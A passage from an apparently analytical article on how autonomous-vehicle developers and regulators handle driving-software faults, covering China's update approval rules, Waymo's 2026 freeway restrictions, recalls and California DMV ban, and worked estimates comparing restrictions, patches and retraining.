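China has restricted over-the-air updates more directly. On 25 February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and updates for cars with driver assistance, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. TÜV Rheinland's *Notice on Strengthening the Admission, Recall, and Software Over-the-Air Upgrade Management* reports that they published the notice on 28 February and that it took effect immediately.

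On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed moments after driving in an assisted mode, killing three people. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) summarises media reports that the ministry told carmakers at a meeting in April that they could no longer test software on customers' cars, or send those cars updates without approval. S&P Global's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* describes the approval requirement more narrowly, as applying to updates related to automated driving. One aim was to stop carmakers from using updates to hide defects.

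The ministry also wanted to "reduce frequent OTA [over-the-air] updates". Carmakers sending an emergency update must follow recall procedures and get the market regulator's approval, according to CarNewsChina's *China's MIIT tightens regulations on autonomous driving features, banning key functions* (2025). Waymo updated its whole fleet before deciding on the recall over gates and chains, whereas a carmaker following the Chinese procedure would need the regulator's approval before updating any cars.

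In January 2026, China added a mandatory technical standard for software updates and a voluntary one for recalls by over-the-air update, according to GII Korea's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report*.

#### What a wait costs

An approval rule delays good fixes as well as stopping bad updates. If approval takes 30 days and the invented fleet has to keep its old software in the meantime, the fleet will fail at 7.5 school buses on average before it gets a working fix. Now suppose the developer would have installed a bad update on every car and withdrawn it after three days, and that the update would have failed at one bus in 50. By stopping that update, the authority prevents about 30 failures. On these figures, approval prevents more failures than it causes if the authority stops more than one such update for every four good fixes it delays.

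If the developer uses a staged rollout that starts with 5% of the fleet, the bad update causes only 1.5 failures in three days, so the authority would have to stop five such updates to make up for delaying one good fix. The authority may also miss a bad update, especially one that fails only in rare situations.

The argument for requiring approval before release is much stronger for new features than for safety fixes. The old version has no urgent fault to correct, so a month's delay causes drivers some inconvenience but adds little risk. A regulator could reasonably require approval for new features but let carmakers release narrow safety fixes in stages, provided they submit the test results at the same time.

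## Freeway closures in 2026: restriction, update, return and a second restriction

Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026 because its driverless cars kept entering closed roads and lanes. After the May restriction, it updated the software and returned the cars to freeways. Less than five months later, it took them off again, this time after a regulator had acted.

### April to June: recall 26E035

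On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo later reported to NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee began meeting about the incidents on 20 April. The cars had not recognised the signs, but the closures were planned, so Waymo could have known about them beforehand.

The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. Waymo didn't explain what the mitigations were. Adding published closure schedules to the cars' maps would fit the description.

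Waymo also didn't report how long the April limits lasted or which freeways they covered. By 18 May its cars were driving on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, where seven drove between cones marking off an adjacent lane and entered an active construction zone. On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami and said it expected to resume them soon, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026).

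In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a drive through a construction zone that month. He remembered seeing construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. The drive may or may not have been one of the seven entries. Waymo told NHTSA that the committee had also considered "other events", so the 13 entries Waymo listed for April and May are a minimum.

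Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones. A week later it decided to recall all 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver.

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Presumably it returned only updated cars between 25 and 29 June. The freeway restriction had lasted 37 days.

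### Two causes and six measures

Waymo said its cars entered the construction zones because the software didn't recognise them, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It didn't name those hazards. One might be a lorry drifting towards the car, which then moves through a gap in the cones to avoid it. Waymo didn't break down the seven Bay Area entries by cause.

In its amended report of 2 July, Waymo listed what it had changed. The table matches each change to a cause, but this matching is an inference.

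| Change | Cause it addresses | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Zone not recognised | Whenever the sensors pick up enough of the cones and signs |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Other hazard given priority | Only if the car recognises the zone |
| Lower speed | Neither; it limits the harm after a mistake | Only if the car detects that it may be in a zone |
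| Better response to emergency vehicles | Neither; it helps police and fire crews deal with the car | Only if the car detects that it may be in a zone |
| Operational changes to identify planned zones and prevent entry | Zone not recognised | Only if Waymo knows about the closure in advance |
| More remote assistance after a car enters a zone | Neither; it limits the harm after a mistake | Only if the car or the staff notice the entry |

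Three of the four software changes depend on the fourth, better recognition. The operational changes don't depend on recognition, but they cover only planned closures. Neither set of changes covers an unplanned closure that the car fails to recognise.

Waymo also had little chance to test the fix in driverless service before the cars returned to freeways, because they had been off them since May. It had to rely on simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. By the rule of three, if the cars met 300 closures in a row without entering one, Waymo could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. But at a 1% failure rate, a hypothetical fleet that met 1,000 closures a week would still enter about ten of them.

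### October and November: the cars enter closed lanes again

This account of the autumn events draws on press reports about Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, and on statements by Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. According to Rivers, the recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

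The DMV publicly described two incidents. In the first, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the shoulder too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the first incident to 5 November and the second to 6 November.

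Accounts of the Burlingame case differ. Most describe one closure, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the three cars entering closed zones on separate occasions. Three cars running the same version may well make the same mistake at the same cones, so three entries at one closure are closer to one software failure than to three. They would also suggest that Waymo missed a chance to exclude that stretch from its map after the first entry.

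On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The ban became public on 17 November, when the DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It added that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

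Waymo then confirmed that it had also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that freeways had been open to Waymo's cars in five of 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo hasn't said which day between 11 and 17 November it stopped in the other states.

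Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, with the freeway restriction as the interim remedy. It described the recall as a standard step in refining its technology and called it voluntary, although the law requires manufacturers to report safety defects. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

### What the DMV can restrict, and how Waymo can get the limit lifted

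The California DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Its *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for commercial service, lets the department restrict part of a permit when a full suspension isn't necessary. The department can shrink the fleet, cut the hours, require a person in the car, or exclude an area, a type of road or a kind of weather.

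The DMV normally must give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV presumably relied on this power with Waymo, since its statement about the company uses the phrase "imminent hazard".

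To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no deadline for it to decide and no minimum number of test miles. The rules are more specific about adding a new type of road to a permit, which requires an updated safety case and, for a company like Waymo, at least 25,000 autonomous test miles.

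A mileage minimum would be a weak test of how the software handles closures. If test cars met one closure per 500 freeway miles, they would meet about 50 in 25,000 miles. Even if they handled all 50 correctly, that would rule out only a failure rate above about 6%.

The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News. Waymo told CBS it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but it's less clear where. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the ban as covering operation and testing. But *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, and California issues a separate permit for tests with a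 driver. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions supervised tests outside California.

The DMV could apparently have imposed a much broader restriction once Waymo filed the recall. The new rules let it immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, and recall 26E086 appears to cover all 4,488 Waymo vehicles. Waymo's cars have still continued to carry passengers on California's city streets.

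### When the company sets the limit and when the regulator does

In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars entered construction zones. In the autumn, eight incidents over 37 days did not lead it to do the same, as far as public accounts show. These may have looked like isolated mistakes because they were spread out, whereas the seven in May all happened on one day. If Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways after the traffic break on 6 November, it would have avoided the three incidents on 9 November.

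The DMV was not especially fast either, imposing its ban six days after the Burlingame entries. The department depends on reports from police, the public and the company, while Waymo can search its cars' recordings the same day. The new rules let the DMV demand incident data quickly when it suspects an imminent hazard, but it first has to learn of the incident.

A company can also restrict its cars everywhere, while California's ban applies only within the state. If Waymo had done only what the DMV required, cars with the same fault could have kept using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

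Who ends the restriction probably matters more than who starts it. In June, Waymo judged its own fix and returned its cars to freeways nine days after the first of them received the update. It lost fares every day it waited, which gave it a reason to be optimistic about the evidence. The DMV loses no fares, but the public would blame it if a Waymo killed a road worker after the DMV lifted the restriction. So Waymo is more likely to end the restriction too early, and the DMV too late. After one failed return, waiting too long seems the better risk to take, particularly as the cars can still use other roads.

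### Why the remedy did not last

The autumn incidents have at least four possible explanations, and several may be true at once. The June fix may have been too narrow, a later software version may have undone part of it, the cars may have driven many more freeway miles, or they may have encountered a new kind of closure.

Waymo's own description of the remedy suggests that it was narrow. The improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A police traffic break on an open freeway isn't a construction zone, so that improvement probably didn't help on Interstate 280. What happened in Burlingame reflects worse on Waymo, because it involved a freeway construction closure, which the remedy was meant to handle.

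If the remedy had simply been too weak, though, the cars should have started entering closures again soon after they returned to freeways on 25 June. The incidents that Rivers lists begin on 1 October, 98 days later. If there were no earlier ones, something would have changed in the autumn. If 11 independent incidents were equally likely on any day between 25 June and 9 November, the chance of all of them falling in the last 40 days would be about one in a million, or about one in 500 if they involved only five separate closures. But Waymo may have recorded earlier incidents that it didn't list, and it may have returned slowly, with few freeway trips at first.

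More driving could explain some of that change. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. That month the California Public Utilities Commission also approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Neither source gives the number of miles Waymo drove on freeways.

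Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rate fell by only about a fifth. If the June update had made an entry 80% less likely at each closure, this explanation would require the cars to have met roughly four times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring. But the number of recalled systems was only 16% higher in November, and Austin was the only freeway market added since May, when there were four.

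The spring rate is probably too low, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of that time and left some events off its list. If the true rate was twice as high, the number of closures its cars encountered would only have had to double to explain the recurrence. That is possible if Waymo sent more of its trips over freeways. More driving therefore seems to explain the recurrence only if the June update was a fairly modest improvement.

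According to The Straits Times, Waymo attributed the second recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. This wording suggests that the cars failed at a new kind of closure. The failures did change over the year, from closed ramps in Phoenix to coned-off lanes in the Bay Area and then a moving police roadblock. We would expect this pattern if engineers fix each form of a problem as it appears and not the whole group. But the word "unusual" also suits Waymo's interests, and the DMV described the problem as recurring.

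The timing is also consistent with a regression. Waymo installed its update for police hand signals (recall 26E087) from mid-September to 6 November, and the closed-lane incidents began on 1 October. That could easily be a coincidence, since Waymo updates its software often.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation systems, but recall 26E086 also covers the sixth generation. If Waymo had opened freeways to sixth-generation cars by October, some of the incidents may have involved hardware and software that never had the original defect or its remedy.

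Waymo's engineers could distinguish between these explanations fairly quickly by replaying the autumn closures with the June software and sorting the incidents by vehicle and software version. The table shows what they would look for.

| Explanation | What the data would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy too narrow | The June version also fails at closures like those of the spring | The list of changes in the July filing, but no test results |
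| More freeway miles | The share of closures the cars enter has fallen, but they meet many more | Fleet size and service areas, but not freeway miles or the number of closures met |
| New kind of closure | The June version handles closures like those of the spring but fails at the autumn ones | Short descriptions of Burlingame and the traffic break |
| Regression in a later version | The June version handles the autumn closures and the later version doesn't | Rough dates of one update, but not the version on each car |

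Version numbers could be informative even with so few incidents. Suppose cars with the newer version drove half of all freeway miles between 1 October and 6 November. If there were no regression and the incidents were independent, the chance that all eight incidents in that period would involve the newer version would be one in 256. The three incidents on 9 November couldn't be used for this comparison, because every car had the update for hand signals by then.

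The DMV can demand most of this data under the new rules. It can ask Waymo for the place, time, video, vehicle and software version of every incident of a given type, and for what Waymo did to prevent another. Waymo also has to report each car's autonomous miles every quarter, but the rules don't require it to separate freeways from other roads. To work out whether the cars got worse or just encountered more closures, the DMV would have to ask for freeway miles separately, and preferably also for the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

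The answer would also affect how soon the cars can return. If a later version caused a regression, Waymo could fix it by restoring the June behaviour. If the June version fails at the same closures, Waymo needs a broader fix, and the DMV has good reason to ask for tests on kinds of closure that Waymo's cars haven't yet entered.

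## Is this the right order: restrict first, patch second, retrain last?

In 2026, Waymo restricted its cars on freeways, updated the software and lifted the restriction. Within months, the cars were entering closed lanes again. The restriction had worked while it lasted, so the case doesn't count against restricting first, but it raises the question of when a developer should move from one response to the next.

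Neither Waymo nor Tesla seems to have published this order as a policy. Waymo's summary of its safety framework (2020) describes a Field Safety Program that collects, assesses and resolves concerns raised by employees, riders and the public, but it does not specify which type of fix the company tries first.

Tesla's executives have come closest to describing this order when explaining why their robotaxi service is still small. In Tesla's April *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Musk argued against deploying at very large scale while Tesla knew that version 15 would be safer. On the next quarter's call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said Tesla wanted to sort out problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). By October, Tesla planned to extend the service gradually to all hours, faster roads and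 more kinds of weather, as ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reported. These statements are about limiting a service before it fails, and none covers what Tesla does after a failure.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the order rests on four premises:

1. Harm continues while engineers work on a fix.
2. A restriction takes effect faster than a change to the driving software.
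3. A patch arrives sooner than a retrained network.
4. Retraining covers variants of the failure that a patch misses.

The premise about continuing harm is incomplete because a restriction can also do harm, by moving riders to human drivers who may crash more often. The amount of harm depends on the size of the restriction. Closing a few flooded roads moves very few trips to human drivers, while closing a whole city moves many.

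A developer can restrict its vehicles quickly only once it has noticed a pattern of failures. In the school bus case, 38 days passed before Waymo decided on a hotfix, and for much of that time it apparently didn't know what to restrict. Restricting first is still the right order, but it helps only if the developer also detects failures quickly.

Whether patches arrive sooner than retrained models is less clear. Waymo's freeway update took six weeks and its update for officers directing traffic took 26, but the company hasn't disclosed whether either involved retraining, so these times don't show which kind of fix is faster. Both kinds also take time to test and roll out. Since retraining can begin before a patch is finished, a developer should start both at the same time and ship whichever passes its tests first, which will often be the patch.

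Retraining doesn't reliably cover the variants either. Teslarati reported that in 2024 Musk said one FSD release needed far fewer interventions but drove less smoothly, partly because of "too much training on interventions and not enough on normal driving". Replay can help with that, and held-out scenes can reveal the variants that the network still gets wrong. Retraining is still more promising than a patch for situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the developer can leave the patch in place until it has confirmed that retraining worked.

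### Sixty days at one failure a day

An invented example shows how much timing matters. A fleet has one failure a day. A restriction that blocks 90% of the failures can start at once, a patch that stops 80% of them will be ready after 14 days, and a retrained network that removes the fault will be ready after 60 days.

| Response | Calculation | Failures in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for retraining | 60 × 1 | 60 |
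| Patch after 14 days, no restriction | 14 + 46 × 0.2 | About 23 |
| Restrict at once, lift the restriction when the patch arrives | 14 × 0.1 + 46 × 0.2 | About 11 |
| Restrict at once, keep the restriction until retraining, no patch | 60 × 0.1 | 6 |
| Restrict at once, add the patch, keep the restriction until retraining | 14 × 0.1 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.2 | About 2 |

After the developer restricts the cars, the number of failures depends most on when it lifts the restriction. Lifting it on day 14 leads to about 11 failures, compared with about two if it stays until day 60. The developer would have fewer failures with no patch than with one that prompts it to lift the restriction early.

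This also means a faster patch can lead to more failures. If the patch arrives after 7 days and the developer lifts the restriction that day, the fleet has 11.3 failures instead of 10.6, because it spends an extra week with only the patch, which stops fewer failures than the restriction. The result reverses if the patch stops more failures than the restriction. A patch that stops 95% of failures would bring the total down to 3.7, even if the developer lifted the restriction on day 14.

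The figure of about two failures assumes that the restriction and the patch miss cases independently of each other. They may well miss the same ones, such as an unplanned road closure marked with only a few cones. If the patch fails in every case that gets past the restriction, it prevents no further failures while the restriction is in force, and the total is 6. If the two never miss the same case, the total is 1.4. Engineers can estimate the overlap by running the patched software through the encounters that the restriction failed to prevent.

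If the restriction cancels 140 trips a day, keeping it for the extra 46 days cancels 6,440 trips, or nearly 800 for each failure prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the failures are.

A restriction can also make a permanent fix less urgent, which may be one reason Waymo's interim remedy for floods was still in place after seven months.

### Should the service stop until the developer has proved the fix?

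Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's lawyer wrote that it could not let Waymo go on endangering students "while it attempts to implement a fix", according to Government Technology's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs*. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told CNN that Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Futurism.

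Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, takes the district's side in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that Waymo should have excluded loading school buses from its operating domain as soon as it realised its cars were mishandling them. His test is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. He doesn't demand perfection, and he considers a stopped school bus one of the clearest cases.

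He also thinks Waymo no longer deserves to be taken at its word, because it had twice failed to fix the problem. That count is probably too high, because the December recall covered the same update that Waymo had finished installing in November. His other criticism is stronger. Waymo attributed the fault to cars that stopped and then moved off too early, but in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. A patch for moving off too early wouldn't prevent those violations.

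No developer can give the guarantee that the district asked for, because no number of encounters without a mistake can prove that the failure rate is zero. But the two sides could agree on a maximum acceptable failure rate. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses and letting school districts witness the validation. If 20 supervised cars each met five loading buses a day, they could complete 3,000 encounters in 30 school days. If the software made no mistakes, Waymo could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Waymo could collect this evidence while its driverless service was stopped.

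#### The argument from a good average

Waymo defends keeping its cars on the road by arguing that they are safer overall than human drivers. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The article also mentions two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

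Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, Waymo has 91% fewer per mile, and the halt the district wanted would shift 10,000 miles a day from Waymo to human drivers. Over 30 school days, that is 300,000 miles and about 0.055 more serious-injury crashes. At the autumn rate of 1.5 recorded violations a week, the halt would prevent about nine violations over the same period. The halt would therefore reduce serious injuries only if more than about one in 165 violations would have seriously hurt a child.

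The real risk is almost certainly lower. An assistant police chief quoted by Koopman said the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for passing its buses. If one in 165 of those violations had seriously hurt a child, Austin would have had more than 40 such injuries, which would have been national news. So if we count only injuries and the invented mileage is roughly right, Waymo had a reasonable argument against stopping for eight hours a day.

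Waymo had a much weaker argument against a narrower restriction. Koopman points out that the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, and that school districts publish their bus stops with estimated times. Suppose Waymo had prevented all nine violations by routing its cars around those stops, shifting only 200 miles of driving a day to human drivers. The restriction would have been worthwhile if as few as one in about 8,200 violations would have seriously hurt a child.

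A good average safety record therefore doesn't excuse a known fault that the developer can fix or avoid. Waymo could have kept nearly all of its safety advantage while staying away from loading buses, so the relevant comparison was between Waymo with that restriction and Waymo without it, not between Waymo and human drivers. A good average is a reason to keep a restriction narrow, but it justifies having no restriction only when every available one is so broad that it would cause more harm than the fault.

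Crash statistics are also a poor measure of this fault, because a car can pass many school buses illegally without hitting anyone. Koopman notes that most of Waymo's miles were on earlier software versions. The law doesn't let a human driver with an excellent record ignore a stop arm, partly because the child crossing the road never agreed to that risk.

Koopman also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, while he puts the figure for human drivers at about 1%. The real gap is probably smaller because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road. If it drives five times as far as a private car, Waymo's rate per mile would still be 2.4 times the human rate, though some of the violations happened before the hotfix.

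He is less convincing when he argues that human drivers learn faster. About 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second, but that isn't evidence that the fines taught them anything. If 7,000 violations were spread randomly over some 560,000 cars, more than 99% of the cars with one violation would avoid a second by chance.

### Retraining without patches

Some advocates of end-to-end models would skip the patch and put the effort into data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about approval of FSD in Europe, objects to UN rules on driver assistance because they stop the system from taking "intuitive and safe actions based on its learning from training data". The same reasoning applies to limits that Tesla's own programmers might add, because a rule that is right in most situations will sometimes block a better action chosen by the network.

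Skipping patches also avoids correction cascades and clashes between rules. Tesla's removal of its hand-written highway rules in September 2024 offers some support for this. Musk had praised a large improvement between two versions of FSD, but Fortune reported that highway miles per disengagement seemed to rise much more gradually when observers counted only from the removal onwards. This suggests that part of the gain came with the removal, although the figures come from a tracking website and the software may have changed in other ways at the same time.

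Koopman, by contrast, expects end-to-end networks to do better at ordinary driving but to be "unruly" when engineers try to fix how they handle rare cases. He speculates that Waymo's trouble with school buses is an early example. Waymo has not disclosed enough about its software for others to test that idea.

Some faults are also much easier to fix with a rule than by retraining. On Tesla's April call, Musk described robotaxis that tried to turn into a road under construction, drove round the block and tried again, endlessly. A few lines of code outside the network could count the attempts and choose another route after the second. More training data wouldn't help a network whose memory is too short to hold the earlier attempts.

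A developer that avoids patches therefore needs to be more willing to restrict its service. In the 60-day example, waiting for retraining leads to 60 failures without a restriction and six with one, but the restriction reduces service for two months.

### Looking for failures before release

Chang and colleagues, in a position paper from NVIDIA, object to waiting for failures. They want developers to use written sources, such as safety requirements and driver's handbooks, to build a "test space", a structured map of the conditions a system must handle. Engineers would place each failure on the map, identify the underlying condition, and improve the system for every form of that condition, including forms no car has encountered yet.

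A developer can use the written rules on stopped school buses to choose which conditions to vary in simulation. The bus may be ahead or oncoming, the road may be divided or undivided, and the bus may have its lights on, its stop arm out, or both. If children may also be either visible or hidden, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which the developer could simulate before its cars encounter a school bus on the road.

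Chang and colleagues also model the backlog of failures that engineers know about but haven't fixed. With 1,000 possible failures and a 50% chance of fixing each one that turns up, their formula gives a peak backlog of about 250, after nearly 1,400 rounds of retraining. If engineers instead try to fix failures in groups of ten and succeed a third of the time, the peak is about 70, after fewer than 300 rounds. In a real fleet, the developer might need to keep a restriction or a patch in place for each failure in the backlog, so a smaller backlog would save a lot of work.

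This calculation, like the paper's calculation of rounds, leaves out forgetting. The paper's main real-world example is also weaker than it looks. The titles of the two articles it cites suggest that the fire engine crash involved Tesla's older Autopilot, while the school bus failure involved FSD and child-sized dummies, so the two products may have failed for different reasons.

A map built from handbooks would also have gaps. Waymo's school bus fault appeared when a new prediction method led the software to determine that the car was in the bus's way. No driver's handbook lists that condition, so engineers would have had to add it to the map from their knowledge of the software.

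Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs an immediate, targeted fix, but they object to making such fixes the main way of maintaining a system. Their proposal is therefore compatible with the usual order of restricting, patching and then retraining. A developer that looks for failures before release should need emergency restrictions and patches less often, but will still need them when its map of conditions proves incomplete.

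### When to remove a patch

After retraining, a patch may be unnecessary or may have started to cause problems. Engineers can check by running the new network through the same scenes with the patch on and then off. The test needs to include both scenes where the patch should act and scenes where it shouldn't.

In this invented example, a patch makes the car wait for school buses. Engineers test it on 3,000 scenes with a loading bus and 1,000 with a parked bus that the car may pass.

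| Loading buses passed illegally | Needless waits at parked buses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with the patch, 12 without | 5 with the patch, 5 without | Keep the patch |
| 0 with the patch, 12 without | 40 with the patch, 5 without | Keep it for now, and narrow it or retrain again |
| 0 with the patch, 0 without | 40 with the patch, 5 without | Remove it, if the test is large enough |
| 0 with the patch, 0 without | 5 with the patch, 5 without | Remove it, unless it is worth keeping as a backstop |

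By the rule of three, a clean result without the patch in 3,000 scenes rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can run a similar test on real roads without exposing anyone to the unpatched behaviour. They leave the patch on and record each time it overrides the network. If it overrides the network at 12 of 3,000 loading buses, the patch is still necessary. If it never does, the network is probably handling the buses correctly without the patch. This test works only for patches that act on the network's finished plan. It also misses buses that both the network and the patch fail to recognise, so engineers still need video from the buses or another independent record.

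If a patch compensates for an error specific to one network, as the multiplier for speeds at night did, the developer should normally remove the patch in the same release that introduces the retrained network, and test the two changes together.

A patch is worth keeping permanently if it states a rule that hardly ever changes, does little harm when it isn't needed, and prevents a failure too rare and too serious to test by trial and error. A rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm extended meets these conditions, if it includes an exception for a bus parked with its arm out. The network may stop correctly in every test and still fail once in 100,000 encounters, and the patch does almost no harm in the other 99,999.

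If the developer removes a patch, it should keep the tests that came with it, because the next version of the network may need the patch again. Chang and colleagues point out that engineers have to recheck known errors whenever retraining affects them.
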